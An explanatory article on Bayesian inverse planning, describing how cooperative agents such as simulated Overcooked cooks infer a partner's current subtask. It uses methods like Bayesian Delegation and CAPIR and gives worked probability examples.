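# Inferring a Partner's Current Subtask by Bayesian Inverse Planning in Cooperative Tasks

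## The problem: working out what a partner is doing now

Bayesian inverse planning is a method for inferring what an agent is trying to do from what it does. An observer lists the goals the agent might have, computes how a sensible agent would act under each of them, and gives more weight to the goals that make the observed actions sensible. In cooperative tasks the method lets one agent estimate which part of a shared job, or subtask, its partner is doing at the moment, even if the two cannot communicate. (The literature also calls subtasks subgoals, skills or intentions.)

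Estimating a partner's current subtask helps two cooks make a salad together without speaking. They have to chop a tomato and a lettuce, put both on one plate and carry it to the serving point. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to separate three demands on a partner. First, the cooks should split the work where they can, since the chopping takes about half as long if one chops the tomato while the other chops the lettuce. Second, they should work together on a single subtask when that is faster or when neither can manage it alone, for example when only one cook can use the knife and only the other can reach the tomatoes. Third, they should keep out of each other's way throughout, because if they meet in a narrow gap between counters, both are stuck until one steps back.

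A cook who does not know that their partner has gone for the tomato may well go for it too. The partner's movements are the only evidence, and they are often ambiguous. A partner carrying a chopped tomato to the counter may be about to plate it, or may be putting it down to free both hands for the lettuce. The next few steps usually resolve the ambiguity, but an agent that waits for certainty wastes those steps.

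### Planning, and planning in reverse

Researchers usually describe such a job as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of a series of decisions. An MDP has a set of states and actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward or cost for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) give golf as an example in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. The state is the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot, the rule for next states includes the chance that a shot goes astray, and every stroke has a cost of 1. In the salad kitchen, the state is the position and condition of every object and cook. Both cooks act at once and share one reward, which makes the job a multi-agent MDP.

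A policy is a rule that picks an action, or gives a probability to each action, in every state. For example, using a driver from the tee and a putter on the green is part of a policy for golf.

The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. Suppose a cook wants a tomato two squares to the left, and each time step gives a reward of −1 until the cook reaches it. Stepping left has a Q-value of −2, standing still −3 and stepping right −4. If the cook instead wants a lettuce two squares to the right, the values for left and right swap. A step to the left is therefore good evidence that the cook wants the tomato. Standing still is no evidence either way, because its Q-value is the same for both goals.

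Bayes' rule turns evidence of this kind into probabilities. The probability of a subtask after an action is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of the action under that subtask:

P(subtask | action) ∝ P(action | subtask) × P(subtask)

Suppose an observer starts with a 50% probability that a cook wants the tomato and 50% that it wants the lettuce. The observer assumes that the cook steps towards the one it wants 80% of the time and towards the other 20% of the time. One step towards the tomato raises the tomato's probability to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94%. The observer's belief is the set of probabilities it gives to the tomato and the lettuce.

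Inverse planning uses a planner to calculate how likely the partner is to take each action under each possible subtask. The observer solves the planning problem once per subtask to get the Q-value of each action, and assumes that the partner usually takes an action with a high value. The rationality parameter (β) sets how reliably the observer expects the partner to choose high-value actions. The observer can also learn from what the partner did not do. In one of Baker and colleagues' mazes, an agent walks around a wall that has a gap in it. An agent heading for the goal just beyond the gap would have gone through it, so the detour is evidence against that goal.

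Inverse planning formalises one part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and intentions to others and to use them to predict behaviour. Someone uses theory of mind when they watch a colleague search an empty drawer and conclude that the colleague thinks the knife is in there. Both cooks in the salad kitchen can see everything, so they do not form mistaken beliefs of this kind. Baker and colleagues also assumed that the agent had a complete view of its surroundings, so they had to infer only its goal.

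### Partners that learn by trial and error

An agent can also learn to cooperate without a planner or a list of subtasks. In model-free learning, it acts, receives reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. It may learn to carry onions to a pot because reward tended to follow, without an explicit model of the recipe or of what its partner wants. What it learns therefore depends heavily on the partners it trains with.

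Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, has produced agents that beat human experts at competitive games such as Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small game trees to explain why cooperation is different. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the opponent's best reply and expects a payoff of 3, but it gets 7 when a human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent assumes a perfect partner and aims for a payoff of 8, but it gets 1, the worst outcome in the game, when a human partner makes a mistake.

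Copies of one agent can also settle on habits that nobody else shares. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents that Carroll and colleagues trained used only the top one. They would wait for the human to deliver a soup from it while the human was busy filling the bottom one. (Wang and colleagues use "self-play" in another sense, for a test in which all the cooks run the same algorithm. Their agents never train together.)

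Population training replaces the copies with many varied partners. In Carroll and colleagues' version, agents from a population practise in pairs, and copies of the best performers, with altered training settings, regularly replace the worst. Other versions make the partners different from the start. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, trained partners on rewards that encourage or discourage particular chores, so that one partner washes plates at every chance and another leaves them dirty.

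A partner can also be built from recordings of people. Carroll and colleagues collected about 16 games between pairs of humans for each kitchen layout and fitted a neural network to predict a player's next action from the state, a simple form of imitation called behaviour cloning. If people who hold an onion beside a half-full pot nearly always drop it in, the clone will tend to do so too. The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that makes a stuck clone act at random. They then trained a model-free agent with one clone as its partner and used a second clone, fitted to separate games, in place of a human in the tests.

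The hard case for any of these agents is a partner it has never trained or played with. A substitute cook on the first evening in a new restaurant faces the same problem, and so do the cook's new colleagues. Researchers study this case in two overlapping fields, ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination.

### A current subtask and a lasting goal

Much of the work on goal inference concerns goals that don't change. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), the assistant's user picks a goal at the start of an episode, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and keeps it to the end. Every action is then evidence about the same goal, so the assistant can accumulate evidence throughout the episode.

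A subtask may last only a few seconds. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2011), in *CAPIR*, illustrate this with a player who at each step has an 80% chance of staying on the current subtask and a 20% chance of switching to another. This player stays on a subtask for five steps on average and has about an 11% chance of going ten steps without a switch. Older actions therefore reveal less about the current subtask. An observer who weighs all past actions equally will still think the partner is working on the tomato long after the partner has chopped it, while one who looks only at the latest step will misread every sidestep. Baker and colleagues express this trade-off as the probability that the goal changes after any given action. The observer uses the whole history when this probability is zero and only the latest action when it is one.

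The two salad cooks also know more at the start than the assistant that Fern and colleagues describe, which does not know which dish the user wants. Both cooks know the recipe and want the same salad, so each needs to work out only who is doing which part of it now.

A player's preferences can stay the same from one meal to the next. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. A partner that ignores this preference may add onions to a tomato soup and produce a mixture that nobody ordered. Knowing the preference helps predict which subtasks the player will take up, but it isn't enough to tell whether the player is fetching a tomato or a dish at this moment. Conversely, a single trip to the tomatoes reveals the current subtask but is only weak evidence of a preference. Inverse reinforcement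 learning, which is closely related to inverse planning, usually aims to infer the agent's reward function, which is as stable as a preference and specifies how much each outcome is worth to the agent.

Some methods fall in between. Li and colleagues sort a partner into one of several strategy types, each a broader pattern of behaviour than a subtask, and allow the type to change during a game. A partner's long-run habits can also inform the estimate of its current subtask. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) start each new estimate from a count of the subtasks the partner seems to have completed earlier in the game.

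### Where the idea came from

Plan recognition has been a research problem in its own right since 1978, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Many early systems matched behaviour against scripts of typical activities. Later probabilistic systems had to be given a model of how people with a given goal behave, or had to estimate one from large sets of recorded actions. Baker and colleagues instead derived this model from the general principle that people tend to take efficient routes to their goals, given what they believe about the world.

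Baker and colleagues meant inverse planning as a theory of how humans understand one another. Their opening example is a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards a single goal, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished one errand, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to the next. They built a model for each reading: one with a fixed goal, one with goals that can change, and one with subtasks on the way to a final goal. They then compared the models with the judgments of people who watched dots, described as intelligent aliens, move through simple mazes. In the first of three experiments, the model with changing goals matched people's judgments best.

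Fern and colleagues applied similar reasoning to computer assistants. In their model, the hidden-goal MDP, the assistant sees the state and the user's actions but not the goal, and the two take turns. Choosing the assistant's best action is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a fully predictable effect, so no efficient solution is known. They developed approximations for practical use.

CAPIR (Collaborative Action Planning with Intention Recognition), which Nguyen and colleagues presented in 2011, built on an earlier version of this framework from 2010. It moved the inference from the whole task to the current subtask, mainly to reduce the number of states. In their game, a human plays a shepherd and the computer plays a dog, and together they hunt ghosts in a maze. Only the shepherd can shoot, so the dog's job is to cut off the ghosts' escape. With m positions in the maze and n ghosts,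 the number of states grows as m to the power n + 2, so a maze with 100 positions and three ghosts has about ten billion states. Treating each ghost as a separate subtask leaves three problems of about a million states each, which a computer can solve before the game begins. But the dog must then keep working out which ghost the shepherd is after, because the shepherd can change targets.

In CAPIR the human leads and the dog helps, but Bayesian Delegation, an algorithm that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, has no leader. Each agent keeps a probability for each possible task allocation, which assigns every agent, itself included, to a subtask. Some allocations put two agents on the same subtask, which covers the case of the cook with the knife and the cook with the tomatoes. The agents exchange no messages, and no central planner directs them. Goel and colleagues place their agent in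 the line of research that runs from Baker and colleagues through Bayesian Delegation. Their agent combines a Bayesian estimate of the partner's subtask with a large language model that chooses what the agent should do next.

### The test kitchens

Most experiments in this field use simulated kitchens modelled on *Overcooked*, a 2016 video game in which players cook and serve dishes together. Several quite different environments share the game's name.

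Wang and colleagues built small grid kitchens in which cooks work together to prepare a single dish. The cooks chop the food at a knife station, put it on a plate and bring it to a square marked with a star. They all move at the same time, one square at a time, and cannot move through each other. Each can carry one object, and they can pass objects to each other only by setting them on a counter. The game ends at delivery or after 100 time steps. There are three recipes (a tomato, a tomato and a lettuce served separately, and a salad that combines them) and three floor plans. In one plan the cooks can move freely between the two sides of the room, in another they have to go through a bottleneck, and in the third a counter confines each cook to one half.

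In Overcooked-AI, from Carroll and colleagues, players put three onions in a pot without chopping them, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. The team earns 20 points for each soup and tries to serve as many as it can in 400 steps. Each player has six actions: moving in one of four directions, doing nothing, and an "interact" action whose effect depends on what the player is facing. The five original layouts pose different difficulties. For instance, Cramped Room mostly tests whether the players can avoid collisions, while in Forced Coordination neither player can serve a dish alone. Later studies added tomatoes and a choice of orders.

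Burrito is an extension of Overcooked-AI with a longer, busier task. Li and colleagues released the version that Goel and colleagues adapted for their tests. The game has two recipes, one with steak and one with mushrooms, and both also need rice and a tortilla. Players chop and then grill the steak or mushrooms, boil the rice, and wash dirty plates before using them again. Food left on the heat too long catches fire. Li and colleagues also added order timers and a bonus for fast delivery. A game lasts 2,400 steps, or four minutes, and agents choose among 27 high-level actions instead of single moves. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses versions of both Burrito and Overcooked in which the agent has only local observations.

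| | Grid kitchens | Overcooked-AI | Burrito |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used by | Wang and colleagues | Carroll and colleagues | Li and colleagues; Goel and colleagues |
| Job | One dish | As many onion soups as possible | As many burritos as possible, to order |
| Length of a game | Until delivery, at most 100 steps | 400 steps | 2,400 steps |
| Main measure | Time steps needed (lower is better) | Points, 20 per soup (higher is better) | Points (higher is better) |

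Scores from these environments cannot be compared with each other. In the grid kitchens, a score of 60 means the players took 60 time steps to make one dish, and lower is better. In Overcooked-AI, it means they made three soups. Burrito scores tend to be higher, partly because a game lasts six times as long as in Overcooked-AI, and Burrito awards points for different work. Scores are not comparable even when layouts share a name, since players do different jobs in Overcooked-AI's Forced Coordination layout than in Burrito's.

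## Dividing a task into subtasks

An agent that uses inverse planning can recognise only the subtasks on its list of candidates, because any other subtask starts with a probability of zero and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the partner does. If the list contains only chopping the tomato and chopping the lettuce, and the partner walks off to wash a plate, the agent still divides all of its belief between the two chopping subtasks.

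The list also sets the level of detail. An entry such as "make the salad" would not help a cook decide what to pick up next, and "take a step to the left" would reveal little about where the partner is heading. A designer can write the list by hand. Goel and colleagues did this for Burrito, where the partner may have one of six roles, such as preparing the rice or serving. A program can also derive the list from the rules of the task or learn it from recorded behaviour.

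### Deriving the list from a recipe

Wang and colleagues start from the rules, writing each recipe in STRIPS, a language for planning problems from 1971. A STRIPS problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before an agent can carry it out, and postconditions, which the action makes true. For example, plating a chopped tomato has the precondition that there is a chopped tomato and the postcondition that it is on the plate.

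In Bayesian Delegation, every subtask has the form Merge(X, Y), which means bringing X and Y to the same place. Merge(Tomato.unchopped, Knife) stands for chopping a tomato, because unchopped food becomes chopped when it meets a knife. Merge(Tomato.chopped, Plate[]) puts the chopped tomato on an empty plate. If both objects can move, as the tomato and the plate can, they can meet on any counter. Merge also does not specify who does the work or what route they take.

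A program then searches a graph of the recipe, in which each point is a state of the kitchen's objects and each line is an action that leads from one state to another. It uses breadth-first search, which checks every state one action away from the start, then every state two actions away, and so on until it reaches a finished dish. The program traces all the shortest paths to that dish and adds every action on them to the list. At this stage, a path's length is the number of subtasks in it, not the distance the cooks have to walk.

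Once the cooks have chopped the tomato and lettuce, they can finish the salad in three equally short ways: combine the two and plate the mixture, plate the lettuce and then add the tomato, or plate the tomato and then add the lettuce.

| | Combine first | Plate the lettuce first | Plate the tomato first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chop (two subtasks, in either order) | Merge(Tomato.unchopped, Knife); Merge(Lettuce.unchopped, Knife) | the same | the same |
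| Start assembling | Merge(Tomato.chopped, Lettuce.chopped) | Merge(Lettuce.chopped, Plate[]) | Merge(Tomato.chopped, Plate[]) |
| Finish assembling | Merge([Tomato.chopped, Lettuce.chopped], Plate[]) | Merge(Tomato.chopped, Plate[Lettuce.chopped]) | Merge(Lettuce.chopped, Plate[Tomato.chopped]) |
| Deliver | Merge(Plate[Tomato.chopped, Lettuce.chopped], Delivery) | the same | the same |

Each order takes five subtasks, but the three orders together contain nine different ones, so the cooks have to settle on one order as they work. If one cook puts the tomato on a plate while the other puts the lettuce on a second plate, they are no longer following any of the three orders, and no subtask on the list combines two loaded plates.

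Preconditions reduce the number of subtasks that are possible at each point. At the start of the salad task, only the two chopping subtasks are possible, and in one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, they remained the only candidates for the first seven time steps.

Subtasks also give an agent intermediate goals when rewards are rare. Wang and colleagues tried two standard trial-and-error methods, Q-learning and deep Q-networks, on whole recipes without subtasks, and neither succeeded within the computation they allowed.

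### Task allocations

In Bayesian Delegation, a task allocation gives every agent a subtask. If the subtasks are chopping the tomato and chopping the lettuce, cooks A and B have four possible allocations:

- A chops the tomato and B chops the lettuce.
- A chops the lettuce and B chops the tomato.
- Both work on the tomato.
- Both work on the lettuce.

With k subtasks and n agents, there are k to the power of n possible allocations. Five subtasks give 25 allocations for two agents and 125 for three. If agents may also be idle, each has six options, and three agents have 216 allocations. Wang and colleagues allowed for idleness when they asked human observers to judge, for example, how likely it was that one chef was plating the tomato while the other did nothing.

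Leaving out every allocation in which agents share a subtask would cut the number of allocations from 125 to 60 (5 × 4 × 3). But it would also rule out the case where the cook with the knife and the cook with the tomatoes work on the same subtask. Wang and colleagues tested one agent that assigns zero probability to shared subtasks and another that takes whichever subtask it can finish fastest. Both failed in the kitchen where a counter separates the cooks.

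In a joint subtask, an agent may not be able to tell when its own part is over. Chopping the tomato ends only when the tomato is in pieces, so the cook who passes it across has no way of knowing that it could already be fetching the lettuce. Wang and colleagues describe this as a limitation of their algorithm. A separate subtask for "put the tomato on the counter" would help, but the designer would then have to foresee every handover. With Merge, the agents can discover for themselves that passing food across a counter is efficient.

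### One subtask for each ghost

In CAPIR, Nguyen and colleagues treat each ghost as a separate subtask. The decision process for each subtask includes only the shepherd, the dog and that ghost, so the total number of states grows in proportion to the number of ghosts. In a maze with 100 positions, a fourth ghost adds a million states, whereas without the decomposition it would multiply the number of states by 100.

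A program solves each process in advance by value iteration, which recalculates the future reward available from each state until the values converge. During the game, the dog looks up the results and updates its belief about the shepherd's target. Each update must account for the shepherd switching from any ghost to any other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of subtasks.

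In CAPIR, the dog always helps with the shepherd's target, so with three ghosts it considers only three possibilities. Bayesian Delegation would consider nine, because it allows the two agents to work on different subtasks. CAPIR's shorter list suits a game in which only the shepherd can shoot, but it would not suit two cooks who can often save time by working apart.

The decomposition also relies on the ghosts being largely independent. Nguyen and colleagues can build a required order of capture into the probabilities of switching between subtasks, but the plan for each ghost still ignores the others, so a route that corners one ghost may drive another out of a dead end. Size also remains a difficulty, because although value iteration usually finished in reasonable time, building the tables of states, rewards and transitions took much longer.

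### Learning the list from observation

A new warehouse assistant may know where everything is but not what each job involves. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2016) presents a model that infers what each job involves from the routes workers take. The warehouse has three destinations and nine items in three rows, and a worker can deliver at most one item from each row. Each destination has one or more item lists, such as items 2 and 8, and fetching each item on a list is a subtask. Workers may also pick up other items if this does not lengthen the route, so an observer cannot assume that everything a worker collects is part of the job.

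The model first calculates how well a given item list explains a route. It splits the route at the points where the worker reaches each item and treats every stretch as a roughly efficient path to the next one:

P(route | item list) = the product, over all steps, of P(step | current subtask)

The probability is zero if the worker does not reach the items in the right order. A detour to item 5 is strong evidence that item 5 is on the list, because a worker heading straight for the destination would rarely take that detour. Passing item 5 on the shortest route is much weaker evidence.

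The model must also work out how many item lists a destination has. For this it uses the Chinese restaurant process, a way of sorting observations into groups without fixing the number of groups in advance. Imagine a restaurant with unlimited tables, where each customer is a route and each table has one item list. Customers prefer busy tables but occasionally start a new one. When the model places one of N routes, the starting probabilities are:

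- n / (N − 1 + α) for an existing table with n other routes
- α / (N − 1 + α) for a new table

Nakahashi and colleagues set α to 0.015. If seven of eight routes share a table, the eighth starts with a 99.8% probability of joining that table and a 0.2% probability of getting a new one. The model then weights these probabilities by how well each item list explains the route, so it adds a list only when the existing ones explain a route poorly. It repeats the sorting thousands of times and counts how often each item list appears.

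In the first experiment, 29 people saw eight routes for each of 22 jobs and stated how many item lists the job had and what was on them. The model's probabilities correlated at 0.973 with the share of people who chose each list. The closest alternative model, which analyses each route separately, reached 0.644. In one job, all eight routes included item 5, though never alone. Participants concluded that the job was only to deliver item 5, and the model gave the same result, while the alternative models added lists that the routes did not require.

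The correlation of 0.973 probably overstates the agreement. Each job has 63 possible item lists, most of them implausible, and the correlation is high partly because people and the model both reject the implausible ones. But these easy cases also raise the correlations for the alternatives, so the gap of more than 0.3 still favours the full model.

The second experiment was a simulation in which a helper watches a worker set off, guesses an item the worker needs and fetches it. The worker earns 100 points for completing the job and loses 2 for each action. After learning from only a few routes, the helper scored almost as well as one that knew the true item lists. Its score was stable once it had seen more than two routes, while the alternatives' scores varied widely depending on which routes they saw. But the simulated worker always acted optimally, and the helper showed the worker which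 item it would fetch, neither of which would be true of two cooks working in silence.

The model is also given all nine items from the start. It learns which combinations make up a job, but it could not discover a tenth kind of subtask. Nakahashi and colleagues add that real workers would tend to choose the more efficient of two item lists, a tendency their model does not account for.

Willibald and Lee (2025), in *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, identify subtasks without such a catalogue. A person guides a robot arm by hand through a task such as gripping and locking a box, and a program divides the recording into subtasks. The program treats every position the arm passed through as a possible end of a subtask, and gives each one a score between 0 and 1 by comparing the recorded route with the best possible one. It also groups moments with similar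 features, such as contact force. The robot learned a task that depends heavily on contact from as few as three demonstrations. However, it was learning to do the task itself and had no partner whose actions it needed to interpret.

Reinforcement learning can also produce subtasks, but these may describe only the agent's own behavior. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, train an agent in Overcooked-AI with a varied group of partners. The agent earns an extra reward if each of its skills leads to similar situations with different partners and to situations that differ from those of its other skills. These skills have no names and describe what the agent does, whereas Li and colleagues' broader strategy types, also learned from play, describe the partner.

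### When the partner does something else

Bayes' rule compares only the subtasks on the agent's list with each other. Suppose the list has two subtasks, the partner is doing something else, and each of the partner's steps has a probability of 5% under both. If the agent starts with a belief of 50% in each subtask, its belief doesn't change. If the missing subtask resembles a listed one, the agent can become confident in the wrong subtask. For example, a partner going to a sink beside the tomatoes takes the same steps as one who wants a tomato, so an agent with only the tomato subtask on its list becomes confident that the partner wants a tomato.

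A sensible partner will sometimes do something that isn't on the list of subtasks. In Wang and colleagues' kitchens, the list contains only the subtasks on the shortest recipe paths, so it omits moving a spare plate closer to the serving point, even if that would save time later.

An observer can detect that the partner's subtask may be missing from its list by tracking how well the best entry explains the partner's actions. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) uses this idea for robots that learn what people want from demonstrations and pushes. Low confidence in every hypothesis suggests that the right one is missing. But a wrong hypothesis may explain the input fairly well, in which case the robot treats the mismatch as slight noise. Richer sets of hypotheses make this mistake more likely, because at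 least one hypothesis nearly always fits. The method also cannot distinguish a missing hypothesis from a poor model of how people act. For example, a cook who wanders around the kitchen may be doing an unlisted chore or may just be clumsy.

A designer could add a "something else" entry to the list of subtasks, under which every action is equally likely. In a grid kitchen with five possible moves, each move would have a probability of 20% under this entry. If the entry starts with a probability of 10%, and the partner takes three steps that each have a probability of only 5% under the listed subtasks, the entry's probability rises to about 88%. The agent then has good reason to distrust its list, but it still does not know what the partner is doing.

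When a partner does something a program has no hypothesis for, the program can at least avoid drawing strong conclusions. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a robot learns less from a correction that none of its hypotheses explains. This significantly reduced unintended learning when people's corrections were irrelevant to what the robot could represent. When something goes wrong and no skill on its list fits, Willibald and Lee's robot can add a new one from a person's demonstration. But someone has to give that demonstration, and a partner in the middle of a silent game is unlikely to stop and do so.

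### Proposing new entries

An agent can also generate possibilities as it watches. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studied this in a game where an observer guesses which word someone is building from lettered blocks. The program proposes words that would complete the letters already stacked, then uses inverse planning to discard those that no longer fit the builder's moves. When someone stacks "i" on "nk", "pink" is a natural guess. If they then put "t" on the "p" block, "pink" becomes unlikely, because they would have to remove the "t" to use the "p".

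Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the program's guesses with those of 100 people, each of whom saw half of the 16 scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.33 to 0.36, depending on how many words the program tracked at a time. Full Bayesian inference over all 145 to 807 possible words scored 0.31, and proposals without inverse planning scored 0.30 to 0.32. These differences are small, and the guesses of two halves of the human group overlapped by 0.44. The program's practical advantage is that it achieved similar accuracy to full inference while tracking as few as two words at a time.

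In this game, the proposals come from word frequencies. For household tasks, *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose goals. Given a person's actions, the model proposes several goals with probabilities and is rewarded if those goals make the actions likely, so the true goals don't have to be labelled. The reward also includes a prior that favours plausible goals and a bonus for spreading probability over several goals. Without the prior, the model could score well by proposing a goal that includes every object in the house, since almost any action would then seem useful.

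The best version made simulated household tasks 19.1% faster. The gain fell to 17.0% without the prior, 10.3% with only one proposed goal at a time, and 5.2% without the bonus for variety. In a test with 12 people, the trained model sped up tasks by 19.7%, compared with 2.6% before training. The results support considering several goals at once, although the human test was small.

Doing without a list still has a disadvantage. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) tested a robot assistant with and without a list of the 30 recipes a simulated cook might be making. The cook also stated preferences, such as "sweet" or "breakfast". Without the list, a language model proposed recipes and dropped those that no longer fitted.

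| Extra steps per recipe | Recipes unknown | 30 recipes known |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cannot ask questions | 4.90 | 1.92 |
| Robot can ask questions | 3.12 to 4.10 | 1.64 |

The list more than halved the extra steps when the robot could not ask questions. But when the robot could ask, it identified the right recipe less often with the list (64% of time steps) than without it (75% to 79%).

These methods mostly infer a final goal, such as a word or a recipe. To infer its partner's current subtask, an agent would need finer-grained proposals and would need to revise them each time the partner moves on. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) provides a formal model of assistance without a fixed set of goals, but its evidence comes from conversation. The robot in *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) follows people whose goals change during a task, but it needs a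 predefined set of goals.

A robot may make early mistakes even when its list of possible tasks includes the correct one. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a physical robot used Bayesian Delegation to help one of the researchers cook a recipe from a known set. Its first estimates were noisy, and it poured tomato into the pan instead of the blender and added unnecessary lettuce. The mistakes made the recipe harder to identify, and the robot took ten extra steps.

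## Turning observed actions into a belief about the partner's subtask

An agent that uses Bayesian Delegation updates its probability for each task allocation at every time step, based on the actions it observes. The prior is the probability of an allocation before the agent considers any actions. The likelihood is the probability of the observed actions if every cook is following that allocation. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, which is the agent's belief.

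### The prior

Wang and colleagues give a prior of zero to any allocation with a subtask whose preconditions are not met. The other allocations get more weight if their subtasks are quick:

P(allocation) ∝ the sum, over its subtasks, of 1 / V(subtask)

V is the estimated cost of finishing the subtask from the current state. Each time step costs 1 and moving adds 0.1, so a move costs 1.1 and a wait costs 1. Suppose a cook is three moves from a tomato (a cost of 3.3) and six moves from a lettuce (6.6). For this cook alone, the weights are 0.30 and 0.15, which give the tomato a prior of two thirds and the lettuce one third.

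Because the formula adds the weights, one very quick subtask can give a slow allocation a high weight. An allocation whose two subtasks have costs of 1.1 and 11 gets a weight of 1.0. An allocation whose subtasks both have a cost of 3.3 gets only 0.61, although two cooks working in parallel would finish it in three steps instead of ten.

### The likelihood

To get the likelihood, a softmax function turns the planner's Q-values for each subtask into probabilities:

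P(action | subtask) = exp(β × Q(action)) / the sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions

The partner is more likely to choose actions with higher Q-values, and the rationality parameter β sets how much more likely. If β is zero, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the partner becomes almost certain to choose the best action. Researchers call this assumption about behaviour Boltzmann rationality.

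The division makes the action probabilities add up to 1 for each subtask and stops the agent from counting distance as evidence. Suppose the tomato and the lettuce are both to the left, three and five steps away. Every action has a lower Q-value for the lettuce because the lettuce is further away. Without the division, a step to the left would favour the tomato by about 17 to 1 at β = 1.3, even though a cook heading for either food would take it. With the division, the step favours neither, and distance affects only the prior.

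To get the posterior for an allocation, the agent multiplies its prior by the likelihood of each cook's action at each time step:

P(allocation | history) ∝ P(allocation) × the product, over all cooks and time steps, of P(action | the cook's subtask)

### A worked example

A partner stands in a corridor with a tomato three steps to the left and a lettuce three steps to the right. It can step left, step right or stay. The costs are the ones above, and β is 1.3, the value Wang and colleagues used. The two foods are equally far away, so each has a prior of 0.50.

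If the partner wants the tomato, stepping left has a Q-value of −3.3 because that route takes three steps in total. Staying gives −4.3 because it adds a wait to those three steps. Stepping right gives −5.5 because it uses one step and leaves four more.

| Action | Q-value if it wants the tomato | Probability | Q-value if it wants the lettuce | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −3.3 | 75.2% | −5.5 | 4.3% |
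| Stay | −4.3 | 20.5% | −4.3 | 20.5% |
| Right | −5.5 | 4.3% | −3.3 | 75.2% |

The partner steps left. This action is about 17 times as likely if the partner wants the tomato as if it doesn't (75.2% against 4.3%), so the probability that it wants the tomato rises from 0.50 to 0.95. After a second step left, the odds that it wants the tomato are about 305 to 1, a probability of over 0.99.

The belief would have remained at 0.50 if the partner had stayed put, or if it had stepped left and both foods were to the left. Nguyen and colleagues ran into this problem in one CAPIR level, where a single route could lead to any of three ghosts.

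A moderately uneven prior makes little difference once the partner moves. If the lettuce were six steps away, the tomato would start with a probability of 0.67, but if the partner took one step to the right, this would fall to 0.10.

### Judging oneself from the outside

In Bayesian Delegation, an agent updates its belief from the history that every cook can see. It doesn't use its knowledge of which subtask it has chosen for itself, so it judges its own actions as an outside observer would.

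Suppose two cooks, A and B, both stand between the tomato and the lettuce, and the four possible allocations start out equally likely. A has decided on the tomato but waits, while B steps towards the tomato. Based only on these visible actions, the two allocations in which B takes the tomato now have a probability of 47% each, and the other two have 3% each. If A also counted its own private decision, it would rule out the allocation in which A takes the lettuce and B takes the tomato, which may well be the best way to split the work. Leaving the decision out keeps that allocation open, and its probability rises to 89% if A then steps towards the lettuce.

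The main advantage is that both cooks reason from the same evidence. If each treated its own choice as settled, two cooks who had both chosen the tomato would start from incompatible sets of allocations. With a shared history, they tend towards the same answer. In one salad game, the agents at first gave different allocations of the lettuce similar probabilities, then agreed, without exchanging messages, on who would chop it. Their beliefs can still differ because each agent runs its own planner, which explores at random.

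The disadvantage is that the agent knows its own subtask for certain but doesn't use that knowledge. If it steps aside to let its partner pass, it may treat the step as evidence that it has given up that subtask.

### When the partner changes subtask

Multiplying likelihoods over time makes sense only while the partner stays on one subtask. In Bayesian Delegation, the agent therefore checks at each time step whether the set of possible allocations has changed, which happens when a cook completes a subtask or makes a new one possible. If the set has changed, the agent discards its belief and calculates a new prior from the current state.

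A restart also discards useful evidence. When one cook finishes chopping the tomato, the agent loses the evidence from a second cook's steps towards the lettuce. The new prior makes up for some of this loss because it gives more probability to subtasks that can be finished sooner, and the second cook may already be close to the lettuce.

The rule does not help when a partner abandons a subtask halfway. Suppose the partner in the corridor takes two steps towards the tomato, then turns back. Nobody has completed anything, so there is no restart. The first step back cancels only one of the two earlier steps, so the tomato's probability is still 0.95. It falls to 0.50 after a second step back, and the lettuce becomes the more likely subtask only after a third.

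CAPIR allows for a switch at every time step. Its update has two parts. The first spreads the old belief according to how often players switch, and the second applies Bayes' rule to the latest action:

1. predicted P(subtask i) = the sum, over all subtasks j, of P(switch from j to i) × old P(subtask j)
2. new P(subtask i) ∝ predicted P(subtask i) × P(action | subtask i)

If j and i are the same, the "switch" is the chance that the player stays on that subtask.

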